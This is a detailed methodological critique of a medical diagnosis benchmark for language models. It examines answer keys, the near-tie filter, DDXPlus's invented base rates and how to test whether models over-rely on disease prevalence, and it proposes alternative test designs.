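kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If about 96% of all verdicts were "yes", two physicians would agree 92.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.79 means they agreed about 98% of the time. When one physician rejected a pair, another would also have rejected it about four times in five. So the physicians could recognise badly made pairs, and they found few of them.

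The overall pass rate of 96.1% is inconsistent with the rates for single points, which ranged from 94.3% to 98.2%. A pair had to satisfy all seven points to count as valid, so the overall rate can't be higher than 94.3%. Chen and colleagues may have combined the physicians' answers differently in the two calculations. They revised or removed the 3.9% of sampled pairs that failed, but 3,883 pairs were outside the sample. If those fail at the same rate, about 150 flawed pairs remain, too few to change the scores much.

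A larger problem is that a yes-or-no question about one diagnosis doesn't show whether another is more probable. A physician who reads the altered version of Case 100473 could truthfully call both pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax appropriate diagnoses. High agreement doesn't solve this, because four physicians can all agree that a diagnosis is reasonable even when another is more probable.

A simple way to test the approvals is to show reviewers a random half of the altered cases with the new diagnosis attached and the other half with the old one. If they approved the new diagnosis 96% of the time and the old one 20% of the time, that would be good evidence for the keys. If they approved the old one 90% of the time, the original review would have shown very little. It would be better still to have physicians diagnose the cases without seeing the key, and a sample of the benchmark would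 be enough. With 300 altered cases, the share in which physicians choose the key would have a margin of error of about six percentage points at most.

### The odds in Case 100473

Published figures on pneumothorax and pulmonary embolism allow a rough check of the answer key for the example that Chen and colleagues print. The patient is a 22-year-old male smoker with sudden chest pain and a relative who has had a pneumothorax. In the altered case, he has had a deep vein thrombosis (DVT), and the keyed answer is embolism. The check starts with how often each disease occurs in men like him, then multiplies by a likelihood ratio for each finding that helps distinguish the two.

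1. **Base rates.** Arnesen, Veres and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated lifetime risk of venous thromboembolism in men and women*, followed the whole Danish population for up to 22 years. Men aged 20 to 24 had 13 first clots a year per 100,000, and 39.1% of clots in men of all ages were pulmonary emboli, which gives about 5.1 emboli. For pneumothorax, Muller, Daccord and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Birt-Hogg-Dubé Syndrome Determined Through Epidemiological Data on Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, list a Danish study with 878 first episodes in 7.14 million person-years among men under 40, or 12.3 per 100,000 a year. The prior odds of embolism against pneumothorax are 5.1 to 12.3, or about 1 to 2.4.
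2. **The old clot.** In *Incidence of venous thromboembolism in northern Sweden (VEINS)*, 281 of 343 patients with a clot were having their first, so 18% had had one before. Adding up the Danish rates year by year suggests that only about 0.08% of men have had a clot by the age of 22. If young men with a pneumothorax are like other men in this respect, the likelihood ratio is 18 / 0.08, or 225 in favour of embolism.
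3. **The relative.** About 10% of patients with a primary pneumothorax (one without known lung disease) have a family history, according to *Aetiology of Primary Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, though this estimate rests on two small studies. For other people, Muller and colleagues' rate of 10.55 per 100,000 a year can stand in. Two parents and two siblings who have lived 140 years between them would have about a 1.5% chance of at least one episode. The ratio is about 7 in favour of pneumothorax.
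4. **Smoking.** The review *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* puts the increase in risk from tobacco at up to twentyfold. If a fifth of young men smoke, smokers would then make up 83% of patients with pneumothorax, a ratio of about 4 in its favour.

posterior odds = (5.1 / 12.3) × 225 × (1 / 7) × (1 / 4) ≈ 3.3

Embolism comes out a little over three times as probable as pneumothorax, so the key is probably right. The calculation treats the pain, breathlessness, fast pulse and low oxygen as equally common in both diseases, which is a guess. It also assumes that the findings are independent. Several of the inputs are uncertain enough to matter:

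| Change to the calculation | Odds of embolism against pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 to 1 |
| Smoking favours pneumothorax by 1.5 instead of 4 | 8.9 to 1 |
| Pneumothorax occurs at 24 per 100,000 a year instead of 12.3 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5% of young men with embolism have had an earlier clot instead of 18% | 0.9 to 1 |

The first change is reasonable because fewer than a third of the 243 patients in *CT features associated with contralateral recurrence of spontaneous pneumothorax* were current smokers, far below 83%. The second change uses 24 per 100,000, the top of the range that *Trends in incidence of pneumothorax in England* (Zhong, Goldacre and colleagues, 2024) cites for men of all ages, 17 to 24 per 100,000. Incidence first peaks between ages 15 and 34, so the Danish figure, an average that includes young boys, may be too low for a man of 22.

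The last change matters most. The men in the Swedish study had a mean age of 67.6, so they had had decades to develop an earlier clot. Among young men with embolism, the share with an earlier clot is probably lower than 18%. If it is below about 5%, pneumothorax is the better answer and the answer key is wrong.

The answer key for the base case is much more likely to be right. The man in that version has had a pneumothorax himself, and about 30% of first episodes recur within a year, according to *Thoracoscopy for Spontaneous Pneumothorax*. Even if his risk had since fallen to 1% a year, it would be 1,000 per 100,000 compared with about 5 for embolism, or roughly 200 to 1 before counting the smoking and the relative. Changing his medical history turns this easy case into a fairly close call, so even a model with no fixation should make more mistakes on the changed version.

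Chen and colleagues defend the answer key with an audit log from ECR-Agent, a system they built to resist the trap. In the log, ECR-Agent reaches embolism partly through bad arguments. It treats the old DVT as ruling out pneumothorax, but a man who has had a clot can still have a collapsed lung. It also rates pneumothorax as less likely because the case mentions no imaging, although the case contains no scan showing an embolism either. The accompanying evidence table lists the patient's earlier pneumothorax as support for that diagnosis, although the edit had removed that episode from the case.

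One pair, chosen as an illustration, can't show how many of the other 5,382 keys are right. But the check needed only a few published figures, and the benchmark has only 49 diseases. Its builders could repeat the check for the disease pairs that appear most often in the benchmark and set aside those with odds close to even.

### Near ties in the base cases

The near-tie filter keeps only base cases in which the true disease and its closest competitor have scores within half a percentage point of each other, so neither score can be much above 50%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, nobody could expect to diagnose more than about 50.25% of the base cases correctly, and the limit would usually be lower because most lists contain more than two diseases. Most of the general models diagnosed between 40% and 54% of the base cases correctly, which looks like the effect of such a limit.

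Some systems exceed the 50.25% limit. GPT-5's baseline accuracy is 54.30%, about six standard errors above it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 53.58%, almost five above. ECR-Agent, which had learned from some of MedEinst's training cases, reached 69.49%. The scores therefore can't be the true probabilities for these patients.

The scores come from the commercial diagnostic system that Fansi Tchango and colleagues used, not from the program that generated the patients. Designers of such a system have reasons to keep several diseases under consideration. This one includes questions specifically about the most dangerous candidates, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe the dataset as biased towards diseases with high mortality. A tie between two scores means that this system could not separate the diseases, though someone who knew how the patients had been generated might do so easily.

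Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two small systems to do almost that. Each received a patient's age, sex and one finding, asked questions, and named the disease. The better system was right for 99.21% of test patients after an average of fewer than seven questions, while the commercial system ranked the true disease first for a little over 70%. The better system's list of possible diseases included 22% of those on the commercial system's list. It had learned that the findings usually point to one disease in this invented population.

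The 99.21% accuracy covers the whole test set, and the near ties could be much harder than the rest, but the total number of errors limits how much harder. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several conditions at once, reports 134,529 patients in the DDXPlus test set, so the system made about 1,060 errors. Even if all these errors were among MedEinst's 5,383 base patients, the system would still have diagnosed 80% of those patients correctly, or 61% at the lower end of the published confidence interval.

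So the near ties do not cap accuracy at one half for a system trained on DDXPlus. They may still explain much of the low baseline scores of language models, which rely on ordinary medical knowledge. The commercial system also relies on such knowledge, taken from thousands of papers, and Chen and colleagues selected the patients whose diagnosis it could not decide. The diseases in those patients may be distinguishable through a quirk of the program that generated the cases. For example, the program drew pain ratings evenly from a range of three points either side of a disease's average, so a rating of 4 rules out any disease whose average is 8. A doctor would not use this rule, and a model could learn it only from DDXPlus.

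Case 100473 shows that the ties are not always real, even by medical standards. The published recurrence figures make pneumothorax at least 200 times as likely as embolism in the base case, yet the patient passed the filter. A model that gets the base case wrong in a pair like this one has clearly made a mistake, but in other pairs it may have chosen the medically better answer and been marked wrong.

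Testing the same models on DDXPlus patients in the same format, but without selecting for near ties, would show how much the filter matters. *H-DDx* (2025), a study of how to score lists of diagnoses, has already drawn a suitable sample of 730 patients, in which the diseases occur in the same proportions as in the full dataset. If GPT-5 diagnosed 80% of them correctly, the selection would account for most of its errors on MedEinst's base cases. If it still scored about 54%, the errors would have to come from the format or the model.

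### A population without real base rates

The invented population creates another problem for a benchmark about what is usual, because its base rates can differ from real ones. Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised every base rate below 10% to 10%, so any two diseases that were both below that minimum are equally common in DDXPlus. Pneumothorax and embolism are one such pair, although in Denmark pneumothorax is more than twice as common as embolism in young men.

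For eight of the 49 diseases, including tuberculosis and anaemia, the program also used prevalence (how many people have the disease at one time) where it lacked figures for incidence (how many people develop it in a year). This substitution makes long-lasting diseases look more common among new patients than they are, and Fansi Tchango and colleagues call it one of the major limitations of their method.

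A model that has learned real base rates would therefore have the wrong expectations for these patients and lose marks under the base-case keys. The altered cases have no population, since nobody generated them from disease rates. To ask which disease is more probable for such a patient, one has to imagine a clinic that he has walked into, as in the calculation above for Denmark. Other benchmarks can inherit the problem. *CLIMB*, for instance, estimates prevalence from the DDXPlus training set.

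### Tidy cases and untidy patients

Whoever writes a vignette does part of the diagnosis by choosing which findings to include, whereas in practice a doctor has to ask for them. Fansi Tchango and colleagues acknowledge that their cases include every relevant finding that is present but not necessarily those that are absent. The doctor who reviewed the case of the 79-year-old woman with a pneumothorax complained that her history lacked key questions about her heart. Case 100473 similarly omits whether the man's leg is swollen and whether one side of his chest sounds quiet. A doctor would want to know both, and either answer could settle the diagnosis.

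Vignettes also leave out most of what patients say. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, cite an estimate that less than 20% of the words in a medical conversation are medically significant. They removed the answer options from 512 MedQA diagnostic cases and tested nine open-weight models on three altered versions. One version added ten irrelevant sentences to each case, another used the abbreviations common in clinical notes, and the third used a less formal style. One clinician checked the irrelevant sentences in 51 cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis. Another checked 51 of the restyled cases and judged all of them equivalent to the originals.

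The irrelevant sentences did the most damage. The largest fall was 9.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a quarter of the cases it had been getting right. Cai and colleagues then varied the sentences for this model and one other:

| Version of the cases | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five irrelevant sentences | 29.2% | 35.7% |
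| Ten, scattered through the case | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten, together in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Ten stretches of blank space | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Adding blank space did almost no harm, so the content of the sentences caused the harm, not the extra length. Scattering the sentences, as happens in real conversations, did more harm than keeping them together.

But the two models in the table are small and old. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the largest models in the study, lost little accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 also handled the abbreviations and the new style well. This kind of clutter is probably a minor problem for the strongest models of late 2026, but that may not be true of harder clutter. Cai and colleagues wanted sentences with no bearing on the diagnosis, whereas a real patient may mention an old injury or a relative's illness that seems relevant but isn't.

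Patients may also arrive with a diagnosis of their own. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o mini play the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases. Six models each talked with it for three rounds and then chose from the four answer options. When the patient described the case neutrally, accuracy stayed within six points of accuracy on the written case. When the patient favoured a wrong diagnosis and emphasised the findings that fitted it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 64.0% to 25.0%, the level of random guessing.

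The small difference in the neutral condition is only mildly reassuring about vignettes, because the simulated patient opened by describing the case in detail, including test results, and left the models little to discover. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors in the biased condition matched the patient's theory. But with three wrong options, random errors would match it about a third of the time, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence of the patient's influence.

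Neither study used real patients. Yu and colleagues did use real, matched intensive-care patients, but had no vignette versions of them, so we can't tell from their results whether written cases would have been easier. Testing that would require the same patient in both forms.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, built material of this kind from 1,001 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. Each patient has a real admission note and a stripped version that contains only age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs. The researchers changed one of these details at a time in both versions, for example by raising the heart rate from 89 to 120, which produced 166,731 edited notes. The eight models tested differed substantially in how consistently they adjusted their predictions. Because those predictions were of death and length of stay,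 the study doesn't measure how vignettes affect diagnosis. The same design would work for a diagnostic benchmark, which would make the same edit in a patient's real note and in a vignette of that patient, then compare the trap rates.

Exposure in training could distort paired scores. DDXPlus has been public since 2022, so a model may have been trained on its patients and their diseases, but not on the altered cases before Chen and colleagues wrote them. A model that had memorised a base case would answer it correctly and be likely to repeat the answer for the nearly identical altered case. This would raise both its baseline accuracy and its trap rate, so memorisation would look just like fixation. Baseline scores near 50% suggest that the models tested so far had not memorised many DDXPlus patients. Cai and colleagues make a related point about MedQA, where a large fall in score after harmless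 changes to the questions may be a sign that a model was trained on the originals.

### What invented patients make possible

Real patient records often lack information that a diagnostic test needs. Fansi Tchango and colleagues built DDXPlus partly because hospital databases such as MIMIC record few symptoms, and *H-DDx* uses DDXPlus for the same reason. MIMIC-IV's discharge notes also have demographic details removed for privacy, so Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues had to restore age, sex and ethnicity from separate tables. They used a language model to extract vital signs from the notes, and about 5% of the results needed correcting by hand. Invented cases can be published in full, and every detail in them is deliberate.

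Edits are also easier to control. Two real patients who look alike on paper still differ in many unrecorded ways, any of which might explain why a model treats them differently. In an edited pair, only the edit or noise can explain the difference. The pairs can also be based on real patients. *MediEval* (2026) places true and counterfactual medical statements in the context of real patients, and *DeVisE* edits real notes directly.

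But editing a real record removes its main advantage, a known outcome. The hospital knows what happened to the man with a heart rate of 89, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had been 120. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues could therefore check only whether a prediction moved in the expected direction, and that direction depends on a judgment about what counts as worse. On their scale, a systolic blood pressure of 119 is normal and 120 is high, so a rise of one point should increase the predicted risk of death, which few doctors would expect in an intensive-care patient.

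With an invented population, the missing outcome can be calculated because its makers know the rule that generated every patient. MedEinst doesn't do this, and its altered keys rest on approval instead. Chen and colleagues could train a classifier on DDXPlus's roughly one million labelled training patients, as Fansi Tchango and colleagues did, and run it on the coded version of each altered patient. For Case 100473, they would delete the code for an earlier pneumothorax, add the code for a DVT and read off the probability of each disease. The answer would hold only in a world where Ebola might be as common as pneumonia, and a rare combination of findings could mislead the classifier. Even so, every altered case would have a key that no language model had chosen, and physicians could focus on the cases where the classifier disagrees with the existing key.

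## Whether a trap rate shows reliance on base rates

Suppose a pair has a sound answer key, the model would answer the same way on another run, and the grader reads its answers correctly. Repeating the old diagnosis is then a real mistake, but it could still have several causes. Chen and colleagues settle on one. They write that models which fit general medical data better "develop stronger priors that aggressively filter out low-probability counter-evidence". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

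1. The model diagnosed the base case correctly, so it has the necessary medical knowledge.
2. One finding changed, and the correct diagnosis changed with it.
3. The model repeated its first diagnosis.
4. Therefore it followed the base rate and disregarded the finding.

The conclusion depends on two more premises: that the repeated disease is the more common of the two, and that the model repeated it because it is common. Chen and colleagues did not test either premise.

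### Other reasons to repeat a diagnosis

A correct answer to the base case shows only that the model can identify the first disease. Case 100473 changes a young man's past pneumothorax to a past deep vein thrombosis (DVT), and the model may lack the knowledge of how strongly an old DVT points to embolism. Testers could check this by asking it directly, or by measuring how often it identifies embolism in pairs where embolism is the base diagnosis. Even a model with this knowledge may fail to apply it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models with a good command of clinical facts averaged only 0.25 on tasks that required reasoning with them.

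The model may also have overlooked the finding. Chen and colleagues examined the written reasoning behind three models' errors. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the changed finding, which they call "blindness". They attribute 43% to "underthinking", where the model mentions the finding but analyses it too little, and 22% to "overthinking", where it explains the finding away. They describe the last two figures as shares of the errors in which the model mentioned the finding, but the three figures add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors. GPT-5 classified the errors, including its own, and human experts checked a subset.

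Chen and colleagues attribute blindness to strong priors that screen out unexpected symptoms. But a model could also miss the finding because it is one line near the end of a long form, and would then repeat the old diagnosis whether that disease was common or rare. Moving the line to the top of the form would help separate the two explanations. Underthinking is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues define it as settling on the most likely disease without trying hard enough to rule it out, but the old disease is the right answer if it is still the most likely.

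Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, used stricter categories. They gave four models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. They recorded a "frequency-based matching bias" only when a model had recognised clues to a rare disease and still preferred a common one. The models' main faults in the rare cases were instead neglecting negative findings and failing to recognise specific features. The models also changed their diagnoses often. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the rare disease rose from 32% to 71% once it was given the examination and laboratory results. However, the study tested only one rare disease, which affects several organs and so may be hard to diagnose for reasons unrelated to its rarity.

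A third possibility is that the text shared by the two cases leads the model to keep its first answer. In Case 100473, both versions mention a relative with a pneumothorax. Chen and colleagues print a log in which their own system's output describes the initial diagnosis as "biased by the family history". A family history is evidence about the patient, so a model that gives it too much weight is not favouring base rates over the evidence in the case.

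Finally, the evidence may still be ambiguous after the edit. The published figures gave odds of about 3 to 1 for embolism in the altered version of Case 100473, but plausible changes to the inputs lowered the odds to less than 1 to 1. A model that estimated one of those inputs slightly differently would answer "pneumothorax" again, even if it had no general preference for common diseases.

### What the near-tie filter does to base rates

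Chen and colleagues say they kept only patients with two nearly tied diagnoses so that prior probabilities alone would not be enough to choose between them. Taken literally, this undermines their explanation, because if two diseases have the same base rate, base rates give no reason to prefer either.

The scores they compared already include the patient's findings, however, so what is tied is the posterior odds:

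prior odds × likelihood ratio ≈ 1

A common disease can tie with a rare one only if the findings favour the rare one by the same factor as the base rates favour the common one. Suppose disease A is four times as common as disease B, and the findings favour B by 4 to 1. If the scores were accurate, half of the patients with this tie would have A and half would have B. The base diagnosis would therefore be the rarer disease in about half of such pairs, and a model that repeated it in those pairs would be going against the base rate.

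A model that ignores base rates diagnoses B in all these patients because the findings favour B, so it gets the base case right only when B is the true disease. If it then misses the edit, it repeats B. All its trapped answers name the rarer disease, yet they count towards the persistence trap rate in the same way as answers from a model that always chooses the more common one.

The scores are not accurate probabilities, so the true share of such pairs may be far from half. Someone could find the true share by looking up how common the two diseases in each pair are. These rates would have to come from real populations, because Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised the rates of all rare diseases in DDXPlus to the same minimum.

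In Case 100473 the repeated disease, pneumothorax, is the more common one, at least among young Danish men. But the base rate favours it by a factor of only about 2.4, compared with about 28 for the affected relative and the smoking together. A model that still answers pneumothorax is therefore more likely to be overvaluing these two findings than the base rate.

### Which diseases have high trap rates

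Chen and colleagues also break down their trap rates by disease. They report high rates in almost all models for a group of diseases that includes pulmonary embolism, early HIV infection, pneumonia and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). They point out that embolism and early HIV infection resemble common conditions such as flu and anxiety. If models are missing embolism and diagnosing anxiety instead, that is the kind of error reliance on base rates would produce.

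But Chen and colleagues do not say whether each rate belongs to the disease that the models repeated or the one they missed. Their formula starts from a correct base diagnosis, which suggests the repeated disease. If so, a high rate for embolism means that models kept diagnosing embolism after the correct answer had changed to another disease, possibly a more common one. The paper's comments on embolism and HIV make sense only if these are the missed diseases, but its comments on pneumonia, a common disease that Chen and colleagues think models diagnose too often, make sense only if pneumonia is the repeated one.

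Trap rates also do not closely follow how common each disease is. Influenza is among the most common illnesses on the list, so models that rely on base rates should repeat it consistently, but its trap rate varies widely between models. Chen and colleagues attribute this variation to weaker priors. Pericarditis is uncommon but has a consistently high trap rate. Resemblance alone could produce much of this pattern, because two diseases that look alike are easy to confuse whichever is more common.

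Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison for the same 49 diseases in *MoBayes*. They had GPT-5.4 question and diagnose 50 simulated DDXPlus patients, and compared it with their own system, MoBayes. In that system, a language model handles the conversation and a separate program applies Bayes' rule, using frequencies counted from DDXPlus.

| Correct first diagnosis | Common diseases (20 patients) | Intermediate (17) | Rare (13) |
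|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 71% | 54% |
| MoBayes | 90% | 71% | 69% |

Kesmen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 was as accurate on rare diseases as on common ones, while MoBayes was 21 points less accurate on the rare ones. These results hardly support their claim that the language model does much worse on rare diseases because of a frequency bias from its training text.

Another of their experiments supports the claim better. GPT-5.4 wrote down how often each symptom occurs in each of 18 diseases, and the researchers generated patients from those figures, so a lack of knowledge should not explain its errors. Its score combined accuracy on the cases it answered with the share of cases it answered. GPT-5.4 scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, whereas MoBayes scored 83 and 84 using the same figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 88 to 79 in a parallel test. A preference for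 common diseases would produce this result, although declining to answer more often could also lower the score, and each test had only 50 patients.

If models do prefer common diseases, the preference presumably comes from how often their training text mentions those diseases. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) tested how far such frequencies explain a model's answers. For 719 exam questions, they counted how often each of the five possible diagnoses appeared in the text used to train OLMo 7B, a small open model, and how often it appeared with findings from the question. They then combined the counts using Bayes' rule. This method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly and OLMo 44.1%, but they were often right about different ones. Both were right on 24.8% of questions, compared with 20.6% if their successes had been unrelated. OLMo was therefore doing something other than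 adding up these frequencies. The study does not isolate base rates, because the method also uses the findings. Ranking the options by overall frequency alone, and checking whether OLMo's wrong answers tended to be the frequent ones, would come closer to isolating them.

### One diagnosis for 45 diseases

The clearest case of a model defaulting to a common disease comes from DiagRare, a benchmark that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, listed in 2026 under the title *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors*. It has 696 unpaired vignettes covering 58 diseases, and its builders controlled which findings each vignette describes as present or absent. Five models gave the correct first diagnosis in 31.6% to 100% of the cases.

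The weakest model made 476 errors. In 278 of these it named the same common disease, although the patients had 45 different and unrelated diseases. The benchmark's builders also report the entropy of its diagnoses, a measure of how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

Here p(d) is the share of diagnoses that name disease d. A model that named all 58 diseases equally often would have an entropy of log₂ 58, or 5.86 bits. The weakest model's entropy was 3.33 bits, about the same as that of a model that named only ten diseases, each equally often (2^3.33 ≈ 10).

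A model that kept naming one rare disease would also have low entropy, so low entropy alone does not show reliance on base rates. The evidence for reliance is that the disease this model named most often was a common one. But with only one such disease, it is hard to tell whether the model defaulted to it because it is common or because of something else about it. If base rates were responsible, the model's other wrong answers should also tend to be common diseases, roughly in order of how common they are. The result is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' view that stronger models have the stronger bias, since this model was the weakest of the five and the best made no errors.

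For rare diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the right answer among its first three diagnoses 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* attributes the gap to prevalence, which would mean that Claude identified the right disease but ranked a more common one above it. Confirming this would require knowing which diseases Claude ranked first. Whether the ranking was wrong also depends on the vignettes. Base rates no longer matter if the findings rule out every disease but one, but if the findings only make the rare disease more likely than before, a common disease may still rightly rank first.

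Claude's accuracy rose steadily from 84.5% to 97.0% as the vignettes included more findings described as absent, but fell as they included more that were present. Bayes' rule would predict part of this, because an absent finding can nearly exclude a common disease, while many present findings fit both the common disease and a rare one. If 95% of patients with the common disease have a fever and only 10% of patients with the rare one do, the absence of fever favours the rare disease by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18 to 1. A cough that occurs in 90% of patients with the rare disease and 60% of those with the common one favours the rare disease by only 1.5 to 1.

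Even so, extra findings that favour the right disease should not make a diagnostician less accurate. Claude may have treated shared symptoms as support for the common disease, or the vignettes with more positive findings may have involved diseases that are harder to diagnose. If the first explanation is right, it matters for MedEinst because its edits replace one present finding with another and its cases mention few absent findings.

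### Finding out what base rate a model uses

Reading the base rate directly from the model would be simpler. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so the probability of "pneumothorax" after "The diagnosis is" might serve as the model's estimate of how likely that disease is.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, found that the probabilities models gave to their possible answers were poor estimates of the probability of disease. They gave two open models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. They used the relative probabilities of the answers A (yes) and B (no) to estimate how likely the patient was to have the disease. In pairs of one patient with the disease and one without,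 the patient with the disease got the higher estimate 49.9% of the time on average, no better than chance. All the estimates lay between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. Asking the models to state a percentage instead raised the share of pairs ranked correctly only to 50.9%.

The models did contain useful information that their next-word probabilities didn't reflect. When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the models' internal activations, it predicted sepsis nearly as well as one trained on the raw patient data. Both models are old, and newer ones may produce better percentages. But the probability of a word always depends partly on wording, such as whether the model would write "pulmonary embolism" or "a clot on the lung", so it can't be taken as a base rate.

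A better approach is to ask for the base rate, the likelihoods and the posterior separately. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) does this with a problem that doesn't involve diagnosis. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and the model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. The prompt then adds that one of them recently performed surgery, and the model estimates again. A third question asks what percentages of doctors and nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. The experimenters can then compare the second estimate with the one the model's own figures imply.

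For Case 100473, a tester would ask the model how common pneumothorax and embolism are in 22-year-old men, and what proportion of patients with each have had a DVT. If the model's figures imply embolism but it diagnoses pneumothorax, it has the right figures and fails to combine them. If they imply pneumothorax, the diagnosis is consistent with them, and any error is in the figures. The figures the model states may still differ from whatever produces its diagnosis.

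### Stating the base rate in the case

A tester can supply a base rate instead of asking the model for one. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, using 322 quiz cases from a radiology journal. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each case with three different introductions and asked for three diagnoses in order of likelihood.

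| Introduction | Right answer among the three | Right answer first |
|---|---|---|
| A quiz for radiologists, in which rare diseases are more likely | 70.2% | 60.2% |
| No setting described | 64.9% | 57.8% |
| A patient at a primary care clinic | 59.9% | 52.8% |

The findings were identical, so the stated setting changed the diagnoses, in the direction Bayes' rule requires. In one case, a woman had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare infection associated with intrauterine devices. Claude ranked actinomycosis first when told about the quiz, but with the other two introductions it ranked pelvic inflammatory disease first, which is much more common.

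Fukushima and colleagues treat the model's lower accuracy in the clinic setting as a loss of performance, but many of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, since a common disease is more probable in a clinic than in a quiz. The introductions gave no numerical base rates, so the results can't show whether the model adjusted its answers by the right amount. The quiz introduction also told the model that its goal was to answer correctly, which might have raised accuracy by itself. When only first diagnoses are counted, the difference between the quiz and neutral introductions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

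The experiment also raises the question of which base rates a model follows in an ordinary benchmark. Exam questions feature rare diseases far more often than clinics do. A model that recognises a vignette as a test question might therefore give more weight to rare diseases, and its mistakes could come from relying on exam base rates.

### Crossing prevalence with evidence

To isolate the effect of base rates, a benchmark should vary prevalence and evidence independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a related test for base-rate neglect in people, which compares their decisions about a disease with a low base rate and one with a high base rate and requires no mental arithmetic.

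In the general clinic from the earlier chest-pain example, strain was 20 times as common as embolism, a fast pulse favoured embolism by 5 to 1, and a swollen, tender calf favoured it by 60 to 1. We can add a referral clinic where embolism is twice as common as strain, and have each clinic see one patient with each finding. For each finding, the two clinics' prompts differ only in the stated frequencies of the two conditions. The table gives the probability of embolism and the resulting diagnosis.

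| | General clinic, fast pulse | General clinic, swollen calf | Referral clinic, fast pulse | Referral clinic, swollen calf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 20%, strain | 75%, embolism | 91%, embolism | 99%, embolism |
| Ignores prevalence | 83%, embolism | 98%, embolism | 83%, embolism | 98%, embolism |
| Ignores evidence | 5%, strain | 5%, strain | 67%, embolism | 67%, embolism |
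| Held by the shared text | Strain | Strain | Strain | Strain |

An ordinary pair contains only the two patients from the general clinic. A model that follows base rates and ignores the evidence answers "strain" for both, and so does a model whose answer depends only on the text the two cases share. A tester would count both models as trapped. The referral clinic distinguishes them, because only the model that follows base rates changes its answer there. The model that ignores prevalence never counts as trapped, because it gets the base case wrong.

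Real models will probably fall between these extremes. A simple way to describe them is

log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio) + c

where *a* is the weight that the model gives to the base rate, *b* the weight it gives to the evidence, and *c* any fixed preference for one disease, such as the shared text might create. Bayes' rule sets *a* and *b* to 1 and *c* to 0. Relying too much on base rates means that *a* is larger than *b*.

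Testers can estimate these weights without asking for probabilities, which models may state badly. They would raise the stated prevalence of embolism step by step and record the odds at which the diagnosis changes from strain to embolism:

| | Changes with a fast pulse at | Changes with a swollen calf at | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 to 5 | 1 to 60 | 12 |
| Gives the evidence half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) | 1 to 2.2 | 1 to 7.7 | 3.5 |
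| Favours strain tenfold because of the text | 2 to 1 | 1 to 6 | 12 |

The last two models change at nearly the same point with the swollen calf, so a single finding does not distinguish them. A second finding does, because the ratio is 12 for any model that weighs base rates and evidence equally (60 is 12 times 5) and lower for a model that relies too much on base rates.

The prompt could also state how often each finding occurs in each disease. Ignorance of those frequencies could then no longer explain a model's errors, but the diagnosis would become a calculation, which models may get wrong for other reasons. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that five models with nearly perfect scores erred mainly on questions that required Bayesian reasoning or concerned changing science. Comparing results with and without the figures would show how much of the problem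 is a lack of knowledge. Realistic figures are available for some conditions. For example, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a large US health survey to calculate how likely people with given characteristics are to have diabetes or prediabetes.

Stating the prevalence tests how a model uses a figure it has just read, which may differ from how it uses what it learned in training. To test how it uses what it learned, a benchmark can leave the prevalence out and include edits from a common disease to a rare one and the reverse. The rare-to-common pairs need shared text that suits a patient with the rare disease. Swapping the "original" and "edited" labels on existing pairs wouldn't create them, because the model sees each case separately and the cases would be unchanged. The new diagnosis should also be equally probable in both directions, say 90%, so that neither is harder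 for someone who weighs everything correctly.

Three models could then have the following persistence trap rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Common to rare | Rare to common | All pairs, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies too much on base rates | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Held by the shared text | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Relies too little on base rates | 10% | 50% | 30% |

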